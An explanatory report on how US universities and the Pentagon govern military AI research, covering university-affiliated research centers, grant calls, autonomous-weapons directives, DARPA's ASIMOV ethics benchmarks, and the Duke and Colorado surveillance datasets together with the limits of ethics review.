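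The senate's director told The Diamondback that the university had approved restricted research only "two or three times". ARLIS operates on a larger scale, having taken on hundreds of millions of dollars of defense and intelligence work since then. Faculty could learn about an unusual contract in an engineering department from the yearly account and still know very little about what goes on at ARLIS.

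The system still applies its policy elsewhere. In June 2026, the Baltimore campus approved a new waiver procedure that requires staff to first try to negotiate publication restrictions out of an award (University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Request a Classified and Proprietary Work Waiver* (2026)).

### Boards that cannot see what they govern

The people with the most authority to refuse a project often cannot find out what it involves. Pentagon rules require the chancellor and security officer of the University System of Maryland to hold security clearances, but regents do not need clearances if the board formally excludes them from classified information. The Board of Regents' *Board Resolution on Defense Security Service* (2016) excluded five of the board's 17 members by name. Staff estimated that clearing every member would take six to nine months. They also gave the board the option to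 stop contracting with the Pentagon on matters that could involve classified material. The regents can therefore end all classified work, but an excluded regent could not read a classified project file to decide whether to end that project.

The regents took up the subject again on 31 October 2025. According to the University System of Maryland Board of Regents' *Closed Minutes* (2025), they approved a lease for ARLIS and another security resolution as part of a consent agenda, a group of items that a board passes together without separate debate. The agenda also included a review of the men's golf coach's contract. One regent abstained on the lease. A committee may have looked at the lease more closely beforehand, but the minutes record no discussion of ARLIS's research.

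The University of California, which hosts an Army-sponsored center at Santa Barbara, by contrast lets more of its leaders gain access to classified information. *Regents Policy 1600* covers the governor, the university's president, the chair of the Board of Regents and the provost, among others, and bars each of them from that information until they receive a clearance.

The Kansas regents put a committee of cleared officials in charge of top-secret Pentagon projects at each of two universities, neither of which hosts a UARC. The regents get a yearly update, but in 2015 Kansas State's president, Kirk Schulz, warned them they would be "amazed at the lack of concrete content", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Board of Regents resolutions allow continuation of top-secret research at KU, K-State*.

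Universities that review restricted projects seem to refuse very few of them. For its 2017 decision, the University of Maryland Senate surveyed other members of the Big Ten, a group of large research universities. Illinois approved all its national security requests, about one every two months. Over five years, Michigan approved all 24 requests to accept publication restrictions, although it sometimes made the lead researcher change the participants or find other work for graduate students. Minnesota, which bans restricted research except in extremely rare cases, had used its exception process once since January 2013. The process took about six weeks and involved the university's lawyers and a faculty committee.

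Neither Illinois nor Michigan reported stopping any project, and the conditions Michigan set protected students but did not address how the technology would be used. A 100% approval rate does not prove that the reviews are ineffective, because researchers may drop doubtful projects before applying.

A university's position on classified research can change. Michigan told the Maryland surveyors that it did not accept such research but had applied to do so. By May 2026, its regents were considering how to delegate their duties for classified information, in a form that a Pentagon security official had directed (Lupia, 2026, *Resolution Delegating Duties and Responsibilities Concerning Access to, Management, Handling, and Protection*).

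### The Applied Physics Laboratory and Howard University

Johns Hopkins University runs a far larger center, the Navy-sponsored Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), and keeps it more separate from its students. APL employs more than 8,000 people, over thirty times as many as ARLIS, at its own site in Laurel, Maryland. The university owns APL through a separate company with its own board of managers, and keeps classified research at APL and out of its teaching divisions.

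A dedicated Navy office handles the sponsor's side, including the reviews and the contract, as Rose, in *Navy-Sponsored UARCs*, explains.

At APL, cleared managers and staff can see the classified projects they need to know about. The laboratory's leaders and its board can decline work, and the university, as the owner, could overrule them. A professor in the teaching divisions has no special right to know what a classified project involves, and a trustee without a clearance can see budgets and general aims but not the technical content. This separation protects teaching from secrecy, as the MIT faculty committee wanted. It also means the academics with the most freedom to object have little contact with the research.

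Howard University's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy is much newer. The Department of Defense planned it as the first UARC led by a historically Black university. Tactical autonomy means machines that carry out short-term military tasks on their own, within limits that people set. In January 2023 Howard won a five-year, $90 million contract, with eight other historically Black institutions as partners. Their research covers trust in autonomous systems and how machines work with each other and with people. Training students is a large part of the center's purpose, because the Pentagon wants more Black scientists and engineers in defense research.

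Responsibility is more spread out at Howard than at APL. Howard leads the center, but each partner employs its own researchers and has its own rules. Bowie State University, for instance, belongs to the University System of Maryland, so the regents' policy on classified work applies to its share. A partner could refuse its part of a project, and Howard could then offer that part to someone else. Howard's trustees could refuse the whole project, at some risk to a contract that matters a great deal to a university of its size. Only people with clearance and a need to know could see a classified task, so uncleared faculty and trustees at all nine institutions would have to rely on unclassified summaries.

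### Is this a good way to run military AI research?

A military office that wants to buy an AI system needs advice from someone who can read the classified requirements, understands machine learning and has nothing to sell. Few people outside affiliated research centers meet all three conditions. ARLIS, for example, created a standard method that Pentagon and intelligence programs now use to assess commercial intelligence tools. Companies can also show a center proprietary data they would hesitate to show a competitor, because the center is not allowed to compete with them for production work.

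Long contracts also preserve knowledge, which can make AI safer. Staff who watched an earlier system fail can recognize the same weakness in a new one, and people at a center that has worked with the Navy for decades know more about past systems than officers who change posts every few years. The sponsor has good reason to pay for honest testing too, because it relies on the weapon to recognize its targets correctly.

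The 2013 guide calls the centers independent advisors and, in the same sentence, "answerable only to their DoD customers". The conflict-of-interest rules protect their judgment from companies and from employees' private interests. They offer much less protection from pressure to please the Pentagon, which pays for the work and decides whether a center continues. ARLIS's hundred or so funders may reduce that pressure, since losing one would not close the laboratory. But many are offices of the same government, and ARLIS would lose its special contracting status if the under secretary ended its designation.

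The sponsor has an interest in honest testing of AI that could fail the military, such as a drone that might attack friendly troops. That interest is weaker when the AI does what the sponsor wants but harms other people, such as software that manipulates foreign civilians. An engineer at a center who worried about such a project could tell a manager or the sponsor, but both would have reasons to continue it. The university's president could step in, but only after hearing about the project, and might need a security clearance to understand the complaint.

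Secrecy only partly explains why the public record is thin. Maryland could say whether ARLIS's off-campus projects go through the ethical test in the regents' policy. Each center could publish how many projects it has refused or changed because of possible harm, and who decided, without describing the projects.

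## What Pentagon grant programs ask of AI researchers, and the ethics rules attached

The military shapes a professor's work under an open grant mainly through the grant call, the document describing the research an office wants to fund. The Pentagon's ethics rules for military AI mostly concern weapons and finished systems, and they assign no one to decide whether a campus project should go ahead.

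### What the calls ask for

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined grant calls that the Pentagon published between late 2007 and late 2023. They began with 46,175 documents from the US government's public grants database and kept the 9,292 that came from the Pentagon. They then dropped the non-PDF files, mostly budgets, worksheets and templates, which left 7,187 documents.

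That is far too many calls to read closely, so they used software to find the ones worth reading. A searchable database let them look up words by date and agency. A clustering program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, which identified programs that the Pentagon reissues regularly. A topic model, which sorts text by the words that tend to appear together, divided the material into 40 themes. They then read selected calls for their aims and wording. They did not count how many calls mention the battlefield, and they describe their analysis as indicative, not comprehensive.

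The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship offers professors money for "blue sky" research. Its 2024 call quotes the Pentagon's definition of basic research as study that seeks knowledge without a specific application in mind, but it also requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. The program's goals include new military capabilities and students trained for defense jobs. In 2016, the fellowship's neuroscience topic covered devices that connect brains to machines, to help people recover from brain injuries. In later calls, the purpose of those devices was to connect soldiers with AI systems.

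The Army Research Office was more specific in a call for historically Black colleges and universities. It wanted research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and suggested that the results could support "field artillery targeting". Lidar also guides driverless cars, using the same physics. Another basic research call, on networks of battlefield sensors and devices, offered a path to applied research money, so a project could start out labeled basic research and move toward a usable system within the same program.

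Other calls describe a military product from the start. In 2010 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology for the Pentagon, sought a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles. The camera was supposed to recognize objects and actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, send alerts by text message, and predict what people would do next. In one illustration, a boy carrying a box walks toward a soldier, and the system predicts that the boy will hand it over. Widder and colleagues point out that in a real conflict the soldier might respond with lethal force, so lives could depend on the prediction.

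The calls also show that officials knew about AI's weaknesses. In 2017 and 2018, some complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and several calls ruled out proposals that used it. A few years later, officials were predicting that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years, while still warning that deep learning offered few guarantees about how a system would behave. Widder and colleagues call this the "one small problem" pattern, in which officials praise a technology, admit a flaw and offer money to fix it. Engineers often make progress this way, but in the calls the paper quotes, officials usually respond to a flaw by spending more and seldom consider leaving the task to people.

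### Does the "basic research" label shelter researchers?

Widder and colleagues argue that the "basic research" label lets researchers avoid moral questions by thinking of their work as unconnected to war. Their examples do show that the label is a poor guide to a program's purpose. Someone who took the Army's lidar money believing that basic research has no military application would have been wrong about that program.

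They have much less evidence about what researchers think. They did not interview grant holders. The calls could also support the opposite conclusion, because an applicant who has read the words "field artillery targeting" can hardly claim not to know what the Army wants. Some applicants may use the label to avoid the question. Others may have thought about it and decided that helping the US military is right, or that the military use is too remote to worry about. It would take interviews or surveys to find out how many fall into each group.

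The paper's better evidence of an institution relying on a convenient distinction comes from Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. In a debate over the ethics of this money, its School of Computer Science separated weapons research from other military research. It counted an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as other military research because the university had built no weapons onto it. A university using this definition could develop most of an armed robot without doing weapons research.

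Grant calls also show only what an office hoped to get, not who applied, which proposals won, what the research produced or whether anyone used the results in a weapon. Professors may add a paragraph about soldiers to a project they already wanted to do. Widder and colleagues stress that academics also influence the Pentagon, whose officials adopted new AI techniques in their calls soon after academics had made them popular. To show that military money redirected a field, someone would have to follow a program from the call to the awards, the papers and any later weapons contracts. Widder and colleagues say that a study of awarded contracts would deepen their work.

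### Which ethics rules reach a campus grant

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, seldom applies to university research. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023 without changing its core (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). It covers the development, acquisition, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, according to a critical review by Human Rights Watch (2023). Designers must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If a weapon would select and attack targets on its own, senior officials must usually approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

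Most campus projects take place before the first of those approvals. Suppose a professor trains software to recognize vehicles through fog. The software is not a weapon, so the directive does not require a review. If a contractor later builds it into a drone that attacks vehicles by itself, officials would have to review the drone. By then the professor may have moved on to other work, and the code may be public.

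There is little public evidence that the senior review has been used, even for weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review, which the deputy secretary can do for urgent military need. The Pentagon's later statements were more ambiguous, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is "appropriate". Some officers have believed that the directive requires a person to authorize every attack, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that it does not.

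In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out that the directive does not define which updates to an approved AI model are "substantial" enough to require new checks. It also does not specify how often officials should re-evaluate a system that keeps learning.

The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, have a wider scope. They require military AI to be:

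- responsible, so that people use judgment and remain accountable for it;
- equitable, so that developers take steps to limit unintended bias;
- traceable, so that staff understand the technology and how it was developed;
- reliable, with defined uses and testing for those uses;
- governable, so that people can shut it down if it behaves in unintended ways.

The Pentagon's commitment to its AI principles covers designing and developing AI as well as using it, according to DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), a call for research proposals. On paper, the principles apply at an earlier stage than the weapons directive and to more kinds of AI. But they are standards for the Pentagon's own systems and do not set up a review of grants, so a professor studying learning algorithms may never have to show that the work meets them.

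DARPA's advisers on ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) can get involved while research is under way. In the ASIMOV program, they advise the research teams, help define the test conditions and review the results. The call for proposals says DARPA will review the advisers' input, but it gives them no power to reject a proposal or stop a project. DARPA did not intend to request a formal Pentagon advisory committee, which would normally have to hold open meetings and make its records public. The advisers are assigned to particular programs, so a professor funded by a program without them may never hear from one.

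In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. A White House memorandum ordered a review and update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished that update. A Senate committee has also approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

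In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command would probably increase demand for autonomy research, some of it at universities. There is little sign that any of these changes would add an ethics review for campus grants.

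### ASIMOV: ethics as a research product

DARPA has also paid researchers to try to measure ethics. Its ASIMOV program, which opened for proposals in January 2024, aims to produce benchmarks, sets of tests that score how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous weapon would behave in it. The program focuses on autonomous weapons because DARPA considers them the hardest case, but it does not build weapons or the software that controls them. DARPA compares the idea to technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s for judging how mature a technology is.

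DARPA mostly treats ethics as following military rules. It draws the values from military doctrine, the laws of war and rules of engagement, and on its *ASIMOV* program page it describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work. Such a benchmark could show whether a drone would attack a target on a no-strike list. It is less suited to judging whether the commander should have ordered the mission, although DARPA did invite applicants in its call to consider principles about when going to war is justified.

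By December 2024, DARPA had awarded seven contracts (DARPA, 2024). Six went to companies: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, and Systems & Technology Research. The seventh went to the University of New South Wales, where Toby Walsh, who organized the KAIST boycott, is a professor. Academics from Arizona State University are working with the New South Wales team, according to *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (Arizona State University, 2025). Kitware's contract was worth $3.9 million (Kitware, 2024), and CoVar's was worth $8 million, according to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*.

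DARPA uses three metrics to judge the teams' benchmarks and decide whether to keep funding them.

| Metric | What it measures | Target, first year | Target, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of test situations that the benchmark can score | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which slightly varied situations get the same score | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far a team can cut the number of inputs without losing much coverage or repeatability | None | Not yet set |

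The metrics mostly measure whether the benchmark works consistently, not whether its scores are morally sound. A benchmark could score every situation, give the same answer each time and still rate a reckless weapon highly. DARPA's definition of coverage includes measuring "correctly", but measuring without producing an error also counts. It is largely up to the ELSI advisers and the government's evaluators to notice if a score makes no ethical sense.

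*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed public result. It acknowledges DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but several of its authors work at Kitware and others at Duality, whose simulator the team used. Duality joined ASIMOV in 2025, according to *Duality AI Partners with Two Teams, CoVar and Kitware, on DARPA Program* (Military Embedded Systems, 2025). The team also includes researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Texas A&M University, so academics may be taking part in ASIMOV even though their universities are not on DARPA's list of contracts.

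The team broke the five AI principles down into 135 checks that a computer can run in a simulation, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. Each check has a difficulty between 0 and 100, set by the easiest of several conditions such as rain, fog and altitude. If the rain rates 20 and every other condition is harder, passing the check counts for 20. REBAR then combines related checks into a score, which is the lowest difficulty among the checks the drone passed, and a confidence figure, which is the share of checks it passed.

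Either number can be misleading on its own. In the paper's worked example, a system passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, so it scores 30 with 100% confidence. On the second run it fails the easiest check, which raises its score to 50 but lowers its confidence to about 67%. An official who looked only at the score would think the second run had gone better. Averaged over both runs, the system scores 40 with 83% confidence.

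Diller and colleagues simulated a small drone searching for military targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations that varied the direction of approach, how well hidden the targets were, and how many civilians were nearby and how close. The drone was good at telling military targets from civilians and usually completed its mission. However, it often marked targets near bystanders when it should not have, even in the easier configurations. Diller and colleagues concluded that the drone should not operate in places likely to have civilians.

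The result is useful because a test of mission success alone would have passed the drone. But it covers only one simple search program in one simulator. The paper's conditions for engaging a target, such as a confident detection and views from several angles, do not mention bystanders, so an engineer might have predicted the failure from the design. The paper also acknowledges that a simulation cannot show whether a physical kill switch works, and that breaking principles down into checks takes a lot of expert labor.

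Much of the difficulty in the paper's example scoring table comes from poor visibility. Fog makes a vehicle harder to identify, but it does not create a moral dilemma as a legitimate target beside a school does. DARPA had said it wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, more than how well they detect objects. REBAR's bystander test comes closer to that aim, and the drone did worst on it.

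ASIMOV was supposed to last 24 months, so contracts awarded in late 2024 would be ending around now. DARPA's program page lists no results, and there seem to be no public figures for coverage or repeatability. When DARPA announced the contracts, the program's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible." The New Republic questioned whether anyone could teach ethics to a machine that has no capacity for doubt. Peggy Wu, a researcher at RTX, told the magazine that doubt in a machine is more like probability, and that the calculations quickly become enormous.

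DARPA promised that the work would be public and the tools open to everyone, but the program has its own guide to controlled unclassified information, and REBAR carries a notice that it was approved for public release. Research on the ethics of weapons can therefore come with some of the same publication controls as research on weapons.

### Should universities review military grants?

A working benchmark would help officials test weapons, but it would come too late to help a professor decide whether to start a project. In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed that universities treat military money as many already treat industry money, with ethics training and administrative oversight. They thought this would be simple to implement and could prevent the most ethically questionable weapons projects. In their 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues went further, recommending that universities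 disclose their military funding and that students and junior researchers work on classified projects only if they opt in. They also suggested that universities consider review boards for the military implications of AI projects, like those for biosafety and human subjects.

Disclosure would be the easiest of these to adopt, because universities already know who pays for their research. The comparison with industry is less helpful for safety, because universities watch company money partly to guard against biased findings, as when a drug maker pays for a trial of its own drug and may want a favorable result. Rules against bias would not address the misuse of targeting software that works as intended. A review board would have to consider what the technology could do and to whom, as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review does.

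The argument against such a board is that openly published research with many possible uses does not need one. Any army can read a published paper, whoever paid for it, so turning down Pentagon money for work that a civilian agency would fund changes little. Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept much of this. In the 2024 paper, they opposed restrictions on basic AI research because the algorithms behind civilian robots also work in weapons and the code spreads too easily to contain. They also wrote that defense-funded research does not seriously threaten academic freedom if it benefits the military only diffusely or is unrelated to combat technology. A board that reviewed every grant would spend much of its time on mathematics whose uses nobody can predict.

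This argument is convincing for some of the calls that Widder and colleagues describe, but not all. A panel could say little about the dangers of network theory, one of the Vannevar Bush fellowship's topics, because the theory has so many uses. The Air Force Research Laboratory's munitions directorate sought much narrower work, on training target-recognition software with synthetic data and on having surveillance sensors pass target information to weapons automatically. Publishing that work would let outsiders look for errors, but its main use would still be in weapons. The grant would also pay for training students in the subject and would strengthen ties with the Air Force, benefits that an army would not get by only reading the paper.

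A university could tell these cases apart fairly easily by reading the grant call. If the call names a weapon function or supplies military data, the project would go to a review panel. Other projects would go ahead as usual. Simmons-Edler and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2024, recommending that government regulation focus on explicit weapons research and military datasets instead of general AI models. A university could not rely on the "basic research" label to decide which projects to review, since the Army's lidar call would have passed.

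This approach has weaknesses too. Officials could write vaguer calls, and professors who join a company's project may never have answered a call. The panel would also need to be independent enough to refuse money that the university depends on. That would be hard at Carnegie Mellon, where a dispute with the Pentagon could put more than 40% of the research budget at risk.

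## The Duke surveillance dataset and the limits of human-subjects review

Duke University's institutional review board, which protects research participants, approved a plan to film people for research on tracking them across several cameras. The researchers departed from the plan and put the footage online, where Chinese surveillance companies and military academies used it. Duke withdrew the data in 2019, but researchers still use copies. Researchers on a similar project in Colorado had their board's approval, which suggests that closer compliance at Duke would have solved only part of the problem.

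### What the cameras recorded

In March 2014, the Duke researchers set up eight cameras around the university's chapel and recorded 85 minutes of video from each, timed for the busy periods between classes. *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking* (Ristani, Solera and colleagues, 2016) released the footage as the DukeMTMC dataset and reported 2,834 different people in more than two million frames. Other accounts often give about 2,000, and the file that labels people in the video lists only 1,812, as Harvey (2021) notes in *Duke MTMC Dataset*.

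Five people spent a year marking everyone's path by hand. The cameras' views mostly did not overlap, so pedestrians kept disappearing into blind spots. A tracking program had to match each person who left one view with the same person appearing later in another. Any laboratory could score its own software against the hand-marked paths.

Ristani and colleagues also proposed a new way to keep score. Older measures counted how often a tracker made a mistake, while theirs counts how long it is right about who is where. It pairs each real person with the computed track that fits best, then counts the correctly identified detections (IDTP), the false ones (IDFP) and the missed ones (IDFN), and combines them:

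IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

A perfect tracker scores 100%. The team's own system scored about 43% across the eight cameras.

The paper illustrates the measure with police following a suspect through an airport. One tracker makes a single mistake and loses the suspect for good at the security checkpoint. Another keeps switching between two labels but has the right one for more of the route, so the police can make an arrest at the gate. The second tracker scores higher on the new measure.

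Carlo Tomasi, the professor who supervised the work, later wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition and had no interest in finding out who people were. That is consistent with the paper, since the software gives each pedestrian only a number. But police who already know a pedestrian's name can attach it to the number. The paper lists security and surveillance among its intended applications, so these uses were foreseeable when the researchers released the data.

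The paper credits one grant from the Army Research Office and two from the National Science Foundation. Judging by their numbers, all three grants appear to date from 2015 or 2016, after the filming. The Army's money may therefore have paid for the later analysis rather than the recording, although Harvey states that the Army also supported the dataset's creation in 2014.

### How the release departed from the approval

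Duke's review board approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data with outsiders only on request, according to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). But the researchers filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. The board investigated only after press reports in 2019, about five years after the filming, and Duke took the website down on 25 April.

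Tomasi apologized in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper. He wrote that he had thought he was following the board's guidance but had failed to consult it "at critical junctures". The team had put up posters at every entrance to the recording area, with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, and nobody had asked. According to the newspaper's follow-up, *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019), reporters could not obtain an image of the posters, and Tomasi did not mention consent forms. The reporters also found no list of the people in the footage, so former students could not easily find out if they were in it.

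The board depended on the researchers to tell it when their plans changed. Any board member could have found the public website, but there is no sign that the board routinely checked published datasets against approved plans.

The open release probably did more harm than the move outdoors. If the researchers had handled requests one by one, Duke would have known who held the footage and could have refused some applicants or asked for copies back. Filming outdoors might have been acceptable if Tomasi had asked. A Duke vice president told the newspaper that outdoor campus areas are public spaces where anyone may be photographed.

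### Who used the footage

DukeMTMC became popular for person re-identification, the task of matching pictures of the same pedestrian from different cameras. Researcher Adam Harvey and technologist Jules LaPlace traced its users through published papers. The Duke Chronicle reported that they counted 143 verified citations from China, nearly 48% of the world total, and 57 from the United States.

The Chinese users included Hikvision, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk. In an article on the Chinese government's tracking of the Uyghur minority, The New York Times had named all four among companies supplying police with facial recognition software. Researchers at two institutions controlled by the Chinese military, the National University of Defense Technology and the Army Engineering University, also tested software on the footage. Harvey found American government users too, including the Department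 of Homeland Security and IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. He acknowledges that the Chinese companies had the same technical reasons for using the data as American and European groups.

These papers show that the organizations tested methods on Duke's footage, but not that any police camera runs software built with it. A Duke spokesman said the university had no way of knowing what people had done with the data. The dataset could still have helped the organizations indirectly, since a company can use a public dataset to compare its methods and then train the best one on its own video.

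Research security rules would probably not have prevented this. The Pentagon's present ban on funding research with institutions on the Section 1286 list covers collaboration, but downloading a file from Duke's website doesn't require any. American policy also encourages researchers to publish fundamental research openly. The board's condition that outsiders request access might have worked, although the board had presumably set it to protect the people in the video.

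### How copies outlived the withdrawal

Other researchers had already turned the footage into new datasets before Duke withdrew it. The most popular, DukeMTMC-ReID, contains 36,411 cropped pictures of individual pedestrians. Its makers could use the original labels to crop them automatically, which is much less work than filming and labeling people from scratch.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured the effect of the withdrawal. They found 1,393 papers that cited DukeMTMC or a dataset derived from it, and read a sample of 275, spread across the years of publication, of which 114 used the data. The sample contained 73 uses in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawal, which suggests several hundred uses that year across all 1,393 papers. Of the 73, 63 were of DukeMTMC-ReID, a derived dataset, and only one was of the original.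 Peng and colleagues could not find the original footage online, but the two most popular derived datasets were still available to download.

Some of the 2020 papers may have come from projects that began before the withdrawal. Some authors may not have known about the withdrawal, because the website disappeared without a notice asking people to stop using the data. Tomasi's explanation appeared in a student newspaper that computer scientists in other countries were unlikely to read. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes this as a wider problem, with no standard process for withdrawing a dataset.

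The license's ban on commercial use did not bar armies or police forces from using the pictures, because they are not commercial users. The license also required derived datasets to carry the same terms, and the four that Peng and colleagues checked did so.

Delay and ignorance are less likely to explain why papers published years later still used the dataset. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) mentions the retraction but still uses the dataset to compare methods. *Vision-Language Attribute Disentanglement and Reinforcement for Lifelong Person Re-Identification* (2026) calls the dataset "officially withdrawn" and replaces it with another in its main experiments. It still reports a supplementary comparison on the withdrawn dataset because some earlier methods have published results only on that dataset. Researchers who want to stop using a dataset may therefore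 have trouble comparing their work with earlier methods.

*A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (Fernando, Dombawala et al., September 2026) tests a new surveillance system on the Duke pictures. The system first compares people's general appearance. If several candidates look alike, it uses an AI model to describe their clothes in words, and compares faces where the picture is clear enough. Its top match was correct for 90.5% of the Duke queries. Researchers are still using footage of people who walked past the chapel in 2014 to improve surveillance, and most of those people have probably never heard of the dataset.

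### A Colorado dataset made with the board's approval

In 2012 and 2013, a team led by the computer scientist Terrance Boult at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs photographed students with a long-range camera behind an office window. The resulting dataset, UnConstrained College Students, includes more than 1,700 people. *Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge* (Günther, Hu and colleagues, 2017) explains that the students were 100 to 150 meters away and did not know about the camera, which gave the researchers the natural poses and partly hidden faces of real surveillance. Harvey's *UnConstrained College Students Dataset* (2021) lists IARPA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Naval Research and Special Operations Command among the funders.

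The Navy wanted a way to recognize threats to its ports, bases and ships, according to *UCCS research for facial recognition proved technology not ready* (Schmidt, 2019). Boult told Schmidt that the review board had found "very little risk", because the camera covered a public place and the team was not identifying people. The board's main concern was that someone might recognize a student in a picture and learn where to find them. The researchers therefore held the data back for about four years, until most of the students would have graduated, and then gave it only to approved applicants who accepted a license.

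These were sensible protections for the students, but they did not address what better face recognition would do to other people. Boult did warn the government that the technology was not accurate enough for some of the places where officials wanted to use it. The best programs identified about 30% of faces correctly in 2013 and about 55% in the later competitions. His warning applies less as the software becomes more accurate.

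The dataset went offline in 2019. Harvey attributes this to his own report, while Boult told Schmidt that the team had taken it down because an error had left location data in the files. It was back by 2024, with more than 85,000 faces, for the University of Zurich's *UCCS Watchlist Challenge*. Entrants had to pick out 1,000 people on a watchlist from the passers-by. The organizers welcomed companies as well as academics.

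### What the rules tell a board to leave out

Neither board had to consider the people the finished technology would track, because the federal rule excludes long-range effects from the risks that boards weigh. Peng and colleagues consider this a more serious limitation than the narrow definition of human-subjects research, which leaves many AI datasets outside the boards' authority.

Boards may still count the value of the knowledge in a study's favor, so the rule treats good and bad consequences differently. At Duke, the board could count better tracking software as valuable knowledge, but it was not supposed to count against the study the possibility that a government would later use that software to follow a minority. A surveillance method therefore has a stronger case before the board the more useful it is expected to be, even if that usefulness also makes it more dangerous to everyone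 outside the study.

Reuse of the data gets even less scrutiny. Federal rules generally exempt research on public information, so an American laboratory that downloaded the Duke footage would often not have needed a full board review. Chinese laboratories were never subject to these rules. The one board with clear authority over DukeMTMC had to act before the footage became public, when nobody knew who would use it.

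There is a reasonable case for keeping long-range effects out of the decision. The rule gives effects on public policy as its example, and a board that could weigh them might block a study of policing or welfare because its members disliked the likely conclusions. Review boards also have little training in predicting how technology will spread, so a board that tried to predict every use of a tracking algorithm could end up deciding by guesswork.

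That argument is strongest for effects that are remote or politically contested. It is weaker for DukeMTMC, whose paper describes police following a suspect, and for the Colorado project, where the Navy's purpose was known from the start. Asking how such a system would treat innocent people did not require predicting the distant future. A review board may still be the wrong body to ask, since changing its remit would also affect medicine and social science.

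Peng and colleagues propose sharing the work among several groups. Dataset makers would monitor how people use their data and tighten access when necessary. Conference committees would require authors to name their datasets, justify using them and check whether anyone had withdrawn them. These conference rules would have discouraged many of the papers that used DukeMTMC after 2019, because academics need conferences to accept their work. The rules would have little effect on a company or military laboratory that never publishes.

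### What the Pentagon's rule adds

Research with Pentagon support must also follow Department of Defense Instruction 3216.02, which the department reissued in 2020. A Pentagon official responsible for human research checks the university's review before work with participants begins. The university must report serious breaches to the department. Superiors may not pressure service members to volunteer. Classified studies face further requirements, including approval from senior department officials.

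The instruction also applies a federal law that, with narrow exceptions, forbids the Pentagon to pay for experiments on people without their informed consent in advance. The law concerns studies in which researchers do something to a person, or interact with them, to measure the effect. It probably does not cover photographing pedestrians from a window, so it is unlikely to have stopped either campus project.

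If Army money had paid for the filming at Duke, a Pentagon official could have examined the plan, and Duke would have had to report the breach once it found out. There seems to be no public account of whether the Army reviewed the project or what it did after the withdrawal. The Pentagon reviewer might also have missed the problem, because the approved plan was sound and the researchers changed it later. The instruction adds protections for study participants but does not require anyone to assess how the sponsor will use a working tracking system.

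### Making money wait for a statement of risks

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review was designed to cover the harms that human-subjects boards leave out. It withholds AI grants until a faculty panel has reviewed each project's risks. According to Bernstein and colleagues, applicants had to state the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to people in other parts of the world. Researchers proposing a project like Duke's would have had to consider people under surveillance in China as well as students in North Carolina.

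A panel reviewing such a proposal could have suggested filming volunteers, releasing the footage only on request, or writing a license that ruled out certain government uses. Schmidt reports that the University of Maryland did similar face recognition research with its subjects' permission, so using volunteers is realistic. But according to Boult, people's faces change slightly when they know about the camera, so the results may apply less well to real surveillance.

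In the first year, harm to minority groups was among the problems the panel raised most often. The finding that the review influenced most respondents' projects rests on only about two dozen survey answers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Every respondent was willing to go through the process again, which is some evidence that researchers would tolerate an additional review. The survey could not show whether the changes prevented any harm, because that would require following the projects for years.

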